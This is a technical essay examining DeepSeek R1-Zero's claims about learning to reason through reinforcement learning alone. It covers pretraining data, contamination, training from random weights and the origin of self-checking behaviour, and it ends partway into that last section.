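In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers report that designing the pattern of the cold-start data "with human priors" gave better performance than R1-Zero. In the later supplement, they call both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning indispensable, with fine-tuning needed mainly for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

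### What other experiments found

Later work offers better tests of the proposed mechanism. Much of it measures entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one.

The clearest support comes from *POPE* (2026), which studies problems that a model almost never solves. The researchers fine-tuned a model on correct solutions that opened with a short piece of a reference solution and continued in the model's own words. Entropy collapsed and stayed low during the reinforcement learning that followed, and the model solved fewer hard problems than one trained with the researchers' own method. They explain that successes on such problems are rare, so a model that keeps writing near-duplicates is unlikely to find one. But their own method also uses the openings of reference solutions, to guide exploration without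 training the model to imitate them. The result is therefore evidence against imitating outside solutions, but not against using them at all.

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that standard fine-tuning caused entropy to collapse. A modified version that kept more of the model's original variety led to better results after reinforcement learning. If changing the fine-tuning method removes much of the harm, then demonstrations themselves are not the problem.

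Other studies found that it helps to train a model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning worked without any fine-tuning, but worked better after a short round of fine-tuning on reasoning the model had generated itself. Because people wrote none of those examples, the benefit can't have come from new human knowledge. The same may be true of some of the benefit of R1's cold start.

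*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defends the conventional order of fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. Several papers had reported that this order performs worse than methods that mix the two in a single stage. The researchers traced these results to software bugs that had weakened the conventional baseline. After they fixed the bugs, the baseline beat all five mixed methods on the kinds of task used in training. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on demonstrations can be a good first step, but the mixed methods also use demonstrations, so the comparison reveals little about training without them.

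A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes a related trade-off. Training a model harder to imitate particular tokens makes the imitation closer, but risks destroying the variety that later reinforcement learning needs for exploration. The survey also describes a finding that reasoning paraphrased by a language model can be better training material than reasoning people wrote, even when the paraphrase contains errors. This supports DeepSeek's complaint that human solutions make poor targets.

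Together, the experiments support a narrower hypothesis than DeepSeek's. Heavy imitation can reduce exploration, no matter who wrote the examples, and this does the most harm on problems the model rarely solves. DeepSeek was right that a strong base model could do without demonstrations, but it has not shown that R1-Zero reasoned better because it had none.

### Did R1-Zero remove the "human bottleneck"?

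The most enthusiastic early assessment of R1-Zero came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition based on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems. Its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) calls R1-Zero more important than R1 because it "removes the human bottleneck". On this view, reasoning systems had depended on experts to write or label chains of thought, which is slow, expensive and limited to the fields where such experts work.

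The foundation tested both models on its puzzles. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model that did not write long chains of thought. The foundation inferred that accurate and readable reasoning doesn't require expert labelling where answers are easy to verify. It also saw R1-Zero as the prototype for a way to improve models with "zero human bottlenecks – even in the training data acquisition itself".

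The first inference is well supported. Nobody wrote solutions for R1-Zero, and it came within two points of R1 on a test that neither model was built for. Demonstrations did make R1 use fewer tokens, about 6,000 per puzzle on average against 11,000 for R1-Zero. ARC Prize also sensibly cautioned that fine-tuning is still necessary for reasoning across a broader range of subjects. R1-Zero's weak results outside mathematics and science support this. For instance, it scored 12.2% on a test of editing code in several programming languages, while R1 scored 53.3%.

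The claim about training data goes too far, because people wrote most of the exam questions, contest problems and bug reports that R1-Zero was trained on, and their answers and tests determined what earned a reward. A developer extending the method to law or history would need thousands of questions with answers that a program can check. The method doesn't need worked solutions, but it is now limited by the supply of questions and verifiers, which cost less per item to produce but are still scarce in many fields.

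ARC Prize also equates fine-tuning with human labelling, which makes R1 look more dependent on human experts than it was. Models wrote most of R1's reasoning examples, and people edited or checked some of them. We therefore can't use the two scores to measure how much human demonstrations help.

Finally, the analysis gives little weight to the base model. It compares R1-Zero's AIME score with "~40% on the base DeepSeek V3", but that figure belongs to the finished chat model, which had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero started from the pretrained model, which scored 15.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the score by more than ARC Prize thought. But the pretrained model's 15.6% still needs explaining, and without those early successes the reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce.

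## What had the base model already absorbed from human text?

DeepSeek-V3-Base already scored higher on the 2024 AIME (15.6%) than GPT-4o, a finished chat model (9.3%). This ability came from pretraining, which DeepSeek describes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek has not released the training text.

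### The pretraining data

Most of the 14.8 trillion tokens were in English or Chinese, which DeepSeek's researchers think may be why R1-Zero mixes the two languages. Since their previous model, DeepSeek-V2, they had raised the share of mathematics and code, added more text in other languages and filtered out more redundant material. They did not publish how much of the text was mathematics or code. The base model's knowledge ends in July 2024.

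Pretraining also took far more computation than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million for the whole corpus. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours on the same type of chip. By this crude measure, about 96% of the computation behind R1-Zero went into predicting text.

DeepSeek pretrained the model on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then trained it briefly on longer ones, first of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000. R1-Zero probably needed the training on longer sequences because its answers could eventually run to 65,536 tokens.

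The base model was strong at mathematics before it received any reward. It solved 89.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 61.6% of those in MATH. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model scored 49.0% on MATH. DeepSeek's test prompts included solved examples, eight for GSM8K and four for MATH, whereas R1-Zero's template had none. But examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the base model must already have had most of the ability these scores measure.

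### What next-token prediction teaches

For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, pretraining reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while 0.9 adds 0.11. Learning anything that helps predict the next token therefore lowers the loss, whether it is spelling, the rules of a notation or a fact about chemistry.

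Some tokens are hard to predict without doing mathematics. Suppose a web page contains the line "x² − 5x + 6 = 0, so (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0". If a model had learned only which symbols are common, it would spread its probability for the last number inside the brackets over many digits, but if it could find two numbers with a sum of 5 and a product of 6, it would put nearly all of that probability on 3. It could also have memorised this equation, which is common in textbooks, but memorisation helps less with the many calculations that appear only once.

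Training to predict text also pushes a model to learn whole methods. After "we proceed by induction", for example, a proof usually deals with the first case and then with the step from one case to the next. By learning to predict such passages, a model learns which methods people use for which problems and how they write them out.

People also correct themselves and each other in writing. In a forum thread, one person may post a wrong solution and another may reply, "That can't be right, because x has to be positive." A model that can detect the mistake will predict the reply better. So DeepSeek's complaint that human answers leave out reflection and checking is fair for polished solutions, but much less fair for the web as a whole. Other researchers have since found self-correction in base models that had received no reinforcement learning.

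DeepSeek also made the exercise harder for a tenth of the documents by moving a piece from the middle to the end, so the model had to predict that piece from the text on both sides. In a document with a proof, this can mean supplying the steps between an assumption and a known conclusion.

DeepSeek's test results before and after reinforcement learning give a rough idea of what pretraining had already supplied:

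| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| DROP | Questions about a given passage | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 15.6 | 77.9 |

The scores for general knowledge and reading barely moved, while the AIME score rose fivefold. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek gave the base model solved examples on several of these tests and did not always let it write out an answer. The SimpleQA score also increased, but R1-Zero's training questions covered mathematics, code, science and logic, so they can hardly have taught it many obscure facts about other subjects. More likely, the base model had already absorbed these facts and R1-Zero got better at retrieving them, or the difference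 in testing accounts for the gap.

### Can R1-Zero's reasoning be "independent of human priors"?

DeepSeek's researchers credit the base model's plausible solutions to the "reasoning trace data" in its pretraining text. They don't define the term, but in context it probably means any text that works through a problem, such as a solved exam question. They infer that the corpus contains such text from the amount of mathematics and code in it, and do not report having measured how much there is.

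This account is partly compatible with their claim that R1-Zero explored reasoning "independent of human priors". The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, not on any human opinion about how to reason, so a method that no person had ever tried would receive the same reward as a familiar one.

At the first training step, the model's probabilities come entirely from pretraining, so a solution method that is absent from human writing may never appear among the 16 attempts.

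This dependence on human text may weaken as training goes on, because each update changes what the model writes next and the KL penalty allowed gradual drift. Answers from late in training could in principle look quite unlike anything on the web. Showing that they do would require examining the trained model's answers, because skipping supervised fine-tuning does not establish it.

DeepSeek's researchers can therefore defend the narrower claim that they didn't show or tell R1-Zero which reasoning methods to use during reinforcement learning. In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, they conclude that pretrained models "inherently" have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The word "inherently" is odd here, because the models get that potential from trillions of tokens of human writing.

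### Answers written by OpenAI's models

Some of that text was written by AI models. DeepSeek's researchers say they used only plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data (text generated by a model for training). But they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledge that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

These answers carry human influence indirectly, because OpenAI trained its chat models on human writing and then on human judgements of what makes a good reply. A page with a question followed by a chatbot's worked answer also looks much like an example for supervised fine-tuning. Although DeepSeek left out the fine-tuning stage, the base model had probably already seen some similar material. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much, since the company gives no figure.

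In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, R1's reasoning might be largely a copy, which would be a more serious objection than a few stray web pages in the training data. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees during peer review at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. DeepSeek also added details about its training data in response to the reviewers' comments.

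Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be 100% sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. He thought it probably hadn't needed to, because other labs had got good results with similar methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's reply as convincing as one could expect in a publication.

Tunstall's argument is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on trusting DeepSeek, but it shows only that the method can work without deliberate copying. The other laboratories also started with pretrained models, and the training data for many of those models presumably included chatbot answers from the web.

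DeepSeek denies intentionally including OpenAI's output in the "cooldown", the last part of pretraining, when the weights change more slowly. Developers often use this period for mid-training, feeding the model selected text rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Synthetic solutions could have a large effect there. DeepSeek says that all the text in this phase occurred naturally and came from web crawling, though a crawled page can contain a chatbot's answer.

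OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months after the base model's knowledge cutoff. If DeepSeek's stated cutoff is accurate, the stray answers came from ordinary chat models. Those answers could have taught the base model to lay out a solution in steps, but not to imitate o1.

DeepSeek's description of its sources is hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it also licenses proprietary datasets from third parties. This is consistent with training "exclusively" on web pages and e-books only if the licensed data consisted of those too, or if DeepSeek did not use it for this model. The commentary described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* lists the opaque disclosure of training data among the study's main failings. The criticism is reasonable, since readers have to take the claim about synthetic data on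 trust, and that claim matters a great deal to how one interprets R1-Zero.

Science News also raised the possibility that feedback from conventional supervised training of V3-Base had carried over into R1-Zero. This seems to be the same mix-up as ARC Prize's, since the chat model DeepSeek-V3 went through supervised fine-tuning, not V3-Base.

### The Qwen2-Math experiment

DeepSeek also tested whether its method needs a base model whose training data included the output of reasoning models. Its researchers started with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 updates and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

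| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's own tuned version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2024 examination has 30 problems, so the score rose from between two and three problems solved to nearly seven. The 2025 result is better evidence because Alibaba released the base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, before that examination took place, so the questions cannot have been in its pretraining data. DeepSeek also says it took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning from competitions before 2023.

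The experiment makes it very unlikely that the method works only by bringing out reasoning that a base model has copied from o1 or its successors. Such copying could still have contributed to R1-Zero's much higher score of 77.9%, though the July 2024 cutoff also makes that less likely.

DeepSeek's researchers say they chose this model to make sure that it had not seen "any reasoning trajectory data". This can only mean the output of reasoning models, because Alibaba's own account shows that the claim would be false if it covered worked solutions in general. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba took partly trained general-purpose models and continued pretraining them on about 700 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, including web pages, code, encyclopedias and exam questions.

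Much of the corpus was also synthetic. Alibaba's researchers had Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat model, extract and improve questions and answers from mathematical documents and write new ones. Qwen2-Math-7B was therefore deliberately trained on many model-written solutions, whereas DeepSeek says such solutions entered its own base model's training data only by accident. So the experiment removes one possible source of borrowed reasoning but adds more model-written solutions, which are another.

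Another weakness of the comparison with Alibaba's tuned version is that both rows in the table show results after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report that Alibaba fine-tuned its version on selected solutions and then applied GRPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used. The base model's score before training would have been a better starting point, but DeepSeek does not give it.

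DeepSeek concludes that the model can "autonomously develop advanced reasoning strategies". The scores alone don't establish this, because a model can also improve by using familiar strategies more reliably.

A different result from DeepSeek suggests that the specialised pretraining mattered. In early experiments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to another model with seven billion weights and to one with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion weights or more, and DeepSeek concluded that its success depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

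But Qwen2-Math-7B was as small as the smaller of the two models that failed. Its training on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics may have made up for its size, though the runs may also have differed in other ways. If this hypothesis is right, what the base model had learned from human text helped determine whether reinforcement learning worked at all.

For its next models, Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba expanded the pretraining corpus to more than a trillion tokens, partly with problems and solutions written by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which had gone through reinforcement learning. A base model can thus be pretrained on text written by an earlier model that has already been post-trained. Researchers who start "zero" training from such a base model skip fine-tuning, but they don't remove the earlier model's influence.

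### Had the model seen the test questions?

The web text used to train a base model may include the questions later used to test it, along with the answers. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive tokens or words (a "10-gram") with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. DeepSeek applied the same filter to its fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning questions.

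The filter catches copied text but misses paraphrases. Suppose a test asks, "In how many ways can five people sit in a row if Anna and Ben must sit together?" A web page might ask how many line-ups of five friends keep two of them side by side. Both answers are 48, but the two versions share no run of ten words. A translation into Chinese would also get through. DeepSeek's researchers admit this limit and warn that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated.

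AIME 2024 falls just outside their warning, but it took place early in the year, so people had months to discuss the problems online in their own words before the base model's July cutoff. Some of the 15.6% and the later 77.9% could therefore come from memory.

Results on newer competitions suggest that memory played a small part. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the cutoff. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024. If it had relied heavily on remembered answers, its score would probably have dropped much more. R1 also scored 143.7 out of 150 on another recent competition, the AMC 12. These AMC and AIME results would have qualified a student for the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad.

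Kambhampati, the *Nature* reviewer, argues in Science News that it is impossible in general to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory, and that a fixed set of questions can't settle it. Testing on problems from new competitions largely rules out remembered answers, but not remembered methods. A model may solve a new problem with a technique that appeared in thousands of older solutions, as a well-prepared student would. Filtering test questions out of the training data makes the scores more trustworthy, but it leaves those older solutions in.

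## Could the same training have started from random weights?

The same training almost certainly could not have started from random weights. R1-Zero's training compares answers to the same question, and a language model with random weights would essentially never write a right answer to compare with the wrong ones.

### The chance of a useful group

Since 16 equal rewards give GRPO nothing to reinforce, the model learns to be more accurate only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If it solves a question with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

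1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all 16 answers are right and that all 16 are wrong. With 32 questions per training step, the formula also gives the number of useful questions per step:

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Useful questions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |
| 2% | 28% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁵¹ | about 10⁻⁵⁰ | practically none |

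The second row uses R1-Zero's starting score on AIME 2024, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports. The 93% is an upper limit because success rates differ between problems. A model that always solved 5 of the 30 problems and never solved the other 25 would average about 17% and produce no mixed groups.

The last row is an estimate for random weights. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens. Suppose a correct answer, with its tags, takes ten particular tokens. A network with random weights is about equally likely to pick any token, so it would write those ten with a probability of (1/128,000)¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁵¹. The expected number of correct answers among the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The estimate is crude, since several wordings may be acceptable, but it could be off by a factor of 10³⁰ without affecting the conclusion.

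The format reward wouldn't help either. A random network is about as unlikely to write the tags in the right order as it is to produce a correct answer, and even if it learned the tags, it would still write nonsense between them.

If the verifier instead accepted a single correct token, blind guessing would produce about 42 right answers in the whole run. But a random network can't interpret the question, so rewarding the answer "5" would mostly make "5" more likely after every question. Similarly, blind guesses at multiple-choice chemistry questions would make nearly all groups mixed without teaching the model any chemistry. Mixed groups are necessary, but success also has to depend on how the model handled the question.

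### Why Go gives a signal from the first game

Even random play in Go produces a winner, because White's 7.5-point compensation rules out a draw. The winner's moves are on average slightly better than the loser's, so a pattern emerges over many games.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right. The opponent improves along with the program, so the program keeps winning about half its games. R1-Zero's questions did not adjust, so a question could be far too hard early in training and trivial later.

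AlphaGo Zero also had its tree search, which might have been what made the blank start possible. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, present a program called QZero that learned from random moves without any search. Its network estimates, for each possible move, how the game will turn out for the player who makes it. Leaving out a term that encourages variety, the training target for a move *a* in position *s* is

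Q(s, a) = r − V(s′)

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and V(s′) is the network's estimate of the opponent's prospects in the next position.

The first three attempts to start training this way failed. The network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. A plausible reason is that a forecast of zero everywhere almost satisfies the equation, since only the last move of a game brings a real result. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" phase, in which the target was the final result, +5 for a win and −5 for a loss. All three attempts with this phase succeeded. They also cut games off at 722 moves and scored the board as it stood, so even an aimless game produced a result.

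After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero settled at 5-dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang equate to an Elo rating of 2,000–2,100. They give ratings of about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search. Top professionals are rated roughly 3,600–3,800, so "mastering" in the paper's title overstates the result. Ratings from different pools of players are only loosely comparable.

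QZero relied on some human design. It received a list of illegal moves, used the board's symmetries and took most of its network design from AlphaGo Zero. Liu and Wang also adjusted its settings often in the first two months. Still, the experiment shows that a Go program can learn from scratch without search, although search makes it far stronger. QZero did need the results of actual games, which are available in Go from the start of training.

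### Tree search over text

DeepSeek's researchers tried to apply AlphaGo Zero's search to language, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They prompted a model to split its answers into tagged reasoning steps, so that a Monte Carlo tree search could try different continuations of each step. A pretrained value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, guided the search. The researchers then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

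They give two reasons for the failure. The first is the number of possible continuations. A Go player has at most 362 choices per move, so ten moves can form at most about 4 × 10²⁵ sequences, compared with about 10⁵¹ for ten tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning because better ones lay beyond the limit.

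The second reason is that DeepSeek could not train a value model to keep getting better at judging partly written answers, as AlphaGo's value network did with board positions to improve its play. A poor value model misdirects every step of the search, and the search then produces poor training data for the next value model.

The researchers say that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and that search can improve a trained model's answers. But they were using pretrained networks, and with random weights the search would have found only gibberish.

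### How much pretraining is enough?

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* recommends using sufficiently large models to test "RL from scratch", because reinforcement learning had failed on DeepSeek's smaller models. Here "from scratch" means starting from a pretrained base model. Reinforcement learning did succeed with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

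In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They pretrained a model with one billion weights, saved copies along the way, and applied GRPO to each copy. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about 1/3,700 of DeepSeek's corpus, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone worked as well as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem and then applying reinforcement learning.

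This threshold is surprisingly low, but it fits the formula, since a 2% success rate gives a mixed group of 16 more than a quarter of the time. The match is loose because the 2% comes from prompts with eight solved examples, and the trained model had none. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved also depended on its random seed, and the 18% comes from the runs that did improve.

Reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder problems in MATH. To address this, Bansal and colleagues quadrupled the model's size, which raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain from it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made that gain much larger. Sampling more answers per question made no difference to the final result.

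Their pretraining text was about 20% mathematics, so a typical web corpus would probably need more tokens to reach the same point. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from synthetic exercises, where reinforcement learning added real ability only on tasks that were difficult for the pretrained model but not out of reach. Every question in R1-Zero's training set would have been out of reach for a model with random weights.

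### Smaller vocabularies and partial credit

One could object that the estimate of 10⁻⁵¹ assumes a very large vocabulary and difficult questions. With ten symbols and two-symbol answers, a random guess is right once in 100 tries, and about 15% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. A developer could start with questions like these and gradually make them harder.

This kind of training works from random weights in a small enough setting. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers, very small relatives of the networks behind language models, from random weights close to zero. Each exercise listed the links of two chains and named a starting point. The network had to find the end of the chain containing that point, and could write intermediate points first. The reward depended only on the final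 answer. With chains of 12 points, the trained network solved 99.3% of test exercises, usually by following the chain link by link.

An attempt ends when the network writes the last point of either chain, and only one of those two endings is right. For chains of 12, the vocabulary has 600 tokens and an attempt can run to 13 tokens, so blind guessing should succeed about 2% of the time, or around 1,000 times in a batch of 50,000 attempts.

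Easy exercises were essential. For a simplified network that already has a slight bias towards moving forwards, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if every exercise requires many steps, learning stalls for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. By contrast, a network trained only on exercises within four steps of the end solved every test exercise, including those that needed 11 steps.

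They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained chat model, on systems of equations where every answer is 0 or 1. Training on hard systems alone left its accuracy on them at 52.9%, barely better than guessing, while training on a mix of easy and hard systems raised it to 96.2%. The model trained only on hard systems must have seen plenty of right and wrong answers, but the right ones were mostly lucky guesses, so rewarding them taught it very little.

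Training from random weights can still fail when there are few choices at each step, if success takes a long sequence of them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes agents that move around a grid. The reward was so rare that agents with random weights could not learn the task, but pretraining helped.

Partial credit can overcome this problem. GRPO needs only a difference in reward within the group, so it can work without any successes if some failures score higher than others. In *Where to Look* (2026), the pretrained model Qwen3.5-9B began with a 0% success rate at navigating to a target viewpoint. GRPO, with a reward that gave credit for progress towards the target, raised the success rate to 26.2%.

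A program can measure progress in navigation, but it is much harder to judge how close a half-finished proof is to being right. DeepSeek's researchers tried a process reward model, a network that scores individual reasoning steps. They found it hard to define a step and to tell whether a given step was correct, and there was also the usual risk that the model being trained would exploit the scorer. A person could mark the steps by hand, but that would add human input.

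Formal logic avoids the difficulty, because a program can check every step. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced Minimo, a transformer that starts from random weights and receives only the axioms of a formal system. It invents conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the attempts. It improved at propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) covers only propositional logic. Its agent has four actions. Three of them each write down an axiom, and the fourth applies the rule that derives Y from X and "X implies Y". Whenever a single formula remains in the agent's workspace, that formula is a theorem. If the agent sets out to prove one theorem and proves another, the researchers train it on the attempt as an example of how to prove the second. The theorem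 "A implies A" has a proof of five actions, which random choices would find about once in 1,000 tries.

The agent went on to discover tens of thousands of theorems and to prove human-written problems it had not trained on. The researchers gave it the axioms, the rule and a procedure for choosing which theorems to reuse, but no example proofs or exercises, so it started about as blank as AlphaGo Zero. But propositional logic is a tiny part of mathematics, and the agent can't read a question in English.

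### Attempts to remove more human input from language models

Researchers who want a model that uses ordinary language have removed other kinds of human input. *Absolute Zero* trains a model on exercises the model writes itself, without question sets or answer keys. Anand and colleagues overlook the human text used in pretraining when they describe its results as achieved "without external supervision of any kind".

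Another approach brings rewards into pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of a document and earns a reward if its prediction matches the actual token. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a chain of thought by how much it raises the probability of the correct token, for example from 20% to 40%.

This gives the model far more exercises than any collection of exam questions, without anyone having to select them. But it doesn't reduce the human input, because human text supplies both the exercises and the answers. Starting this way from random weights would also be slow, because reinforcement learning can't reward the right token until the model guesses it, whereas ordinary pretraining uses that token directly.

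In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose starting training with synthetic tasks instead of human text. They think that predicting text teaches a model superficial patterns that later reinforcement learning can't fully undo. They consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in natural language because the vocabulary is too large, at roughly 40,000 tokens. Their synthetic tasks would therefore use a small vocabulary at first and enlarge it step by step, after which the network's middle layers would be transferred to language.

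Han and colleagues' main evidence comes from Go on a 9 × 9 board. A program trained from scratch won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated strong players and then trained with reinforcement learning. It won 92% when a stricter KL penalty kept the opponent closer to the play it had learned by imitation. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty both programs could eventually reach the same strength. The KL penalty probably held R1-Zero back less, because it let the model drift gradually from its starting point.

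Their experiment with language is less relevant to a blank start because it used a pretrained Qwen model, which they trained to identify vectors at right angles to each other. The model scored 93% on test questions with reinforcement learning alone, against 80% when fine-tuning came first. That is an argument for skipping fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did. The paper doesn't test the proposed transfer from synthetic tasks to language.

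In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) did start language-using agents from random weights. The agents have fewer than 50 million weights and handle narrow tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Before reinforcement learning, however, they learn to imitate the successful attempts of a much larger pretrained model, so they already succeed fairly often when the rewards begin. In the survival game Crafter, one agent scored below its teacher's 12 achievements per game after imitation, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 14.3.

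DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a pretrained model and left out demonstrations. In ZeroHero, Sorokin and colleagues instead skipped general pretraining and trained their agents on demonstrations. The agents were still exposed to human language through the teacher's text.

| Work | Human input removed | Human input kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Question sets and answer keys | Pretrained weights, programming language |
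| *Reinforcement Pre-Training* and *RLP* | Selection of separate exercises | Human text, as exercises and answers |
| Han and colleagues (proposal) | Pretraining on human text, at first | Designed tasks, later training on language |
| Sorokin and colleagues | General pretraining of the agent | Demonstrations by a pretrained model, tasks |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues (small networks) | Pretrained weights, natural language | Designed tasks and answers |
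| Ota and colleagues | Pretrained weights, exercises, natural language | Axioms, inference rule, selection of lemmas |

The systems that learned from random weights without imitation all work in small formal domains. This may reflect a difference between language and games, as well as the amount of computation the search requires. Good play follows from the rules of Go, so a program with enough computing power can work it out. The meaning of "perimeter" is a human convention, and a blank model would have to infer it from whether its answers were marked right. Each mark carries at most one bit of information, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million marks come to less than 700 kilobytes, about the size of one novel in plain text. That is very little information for learning to read exam questions in English and Chinese.

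## Did reinforcement learning invent the model's habit of checking itself?

R1-Zero's base model already went back to check its work from time to time, so reinforcement learning did not invent this habit. Training made it much more common. A reward of one bit per answer can't teach a model English, but it might be able to teach a new habit of this kind.

The evidence is easy to misread because "self-reflection" can mean a word (a revision marker such as "wait"), a behaviour (going back over a step) or an ability (finding and fixing mistakes, so that more answers come out right). A model can write "wait" and then merely repeat itself, or it can test its answer in the original equation without using any such word.

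### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* quotes an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra, the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts retracing its steps. DeepSeek's researchers presented the passage as a sign of what a model can develop when rewarded only for results.

They also counted how often ten words appeared during training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

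The rise in the total is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because "but" and "however" appear in almost any argument. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, also note that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for the length of the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero's correct answers to problems from MATH, the competition set, are about eight times as long as the base model's. DeepSeek's counts and these lengths come from different samples, but they leave open the possibility that the words became no more frequent relative to the length of the answers. Length can't explain the curve for "wait", though, because the count started near zero and an eightfold increase would still leave it very low.

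### Checking in the base model

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups trained smaller models in a similar way and reported aha moments in them too. In a blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether these moments were present before reinforcement learning began. They found signs of self-reflection in every family of base models they tested except Llama 3, but they did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base.

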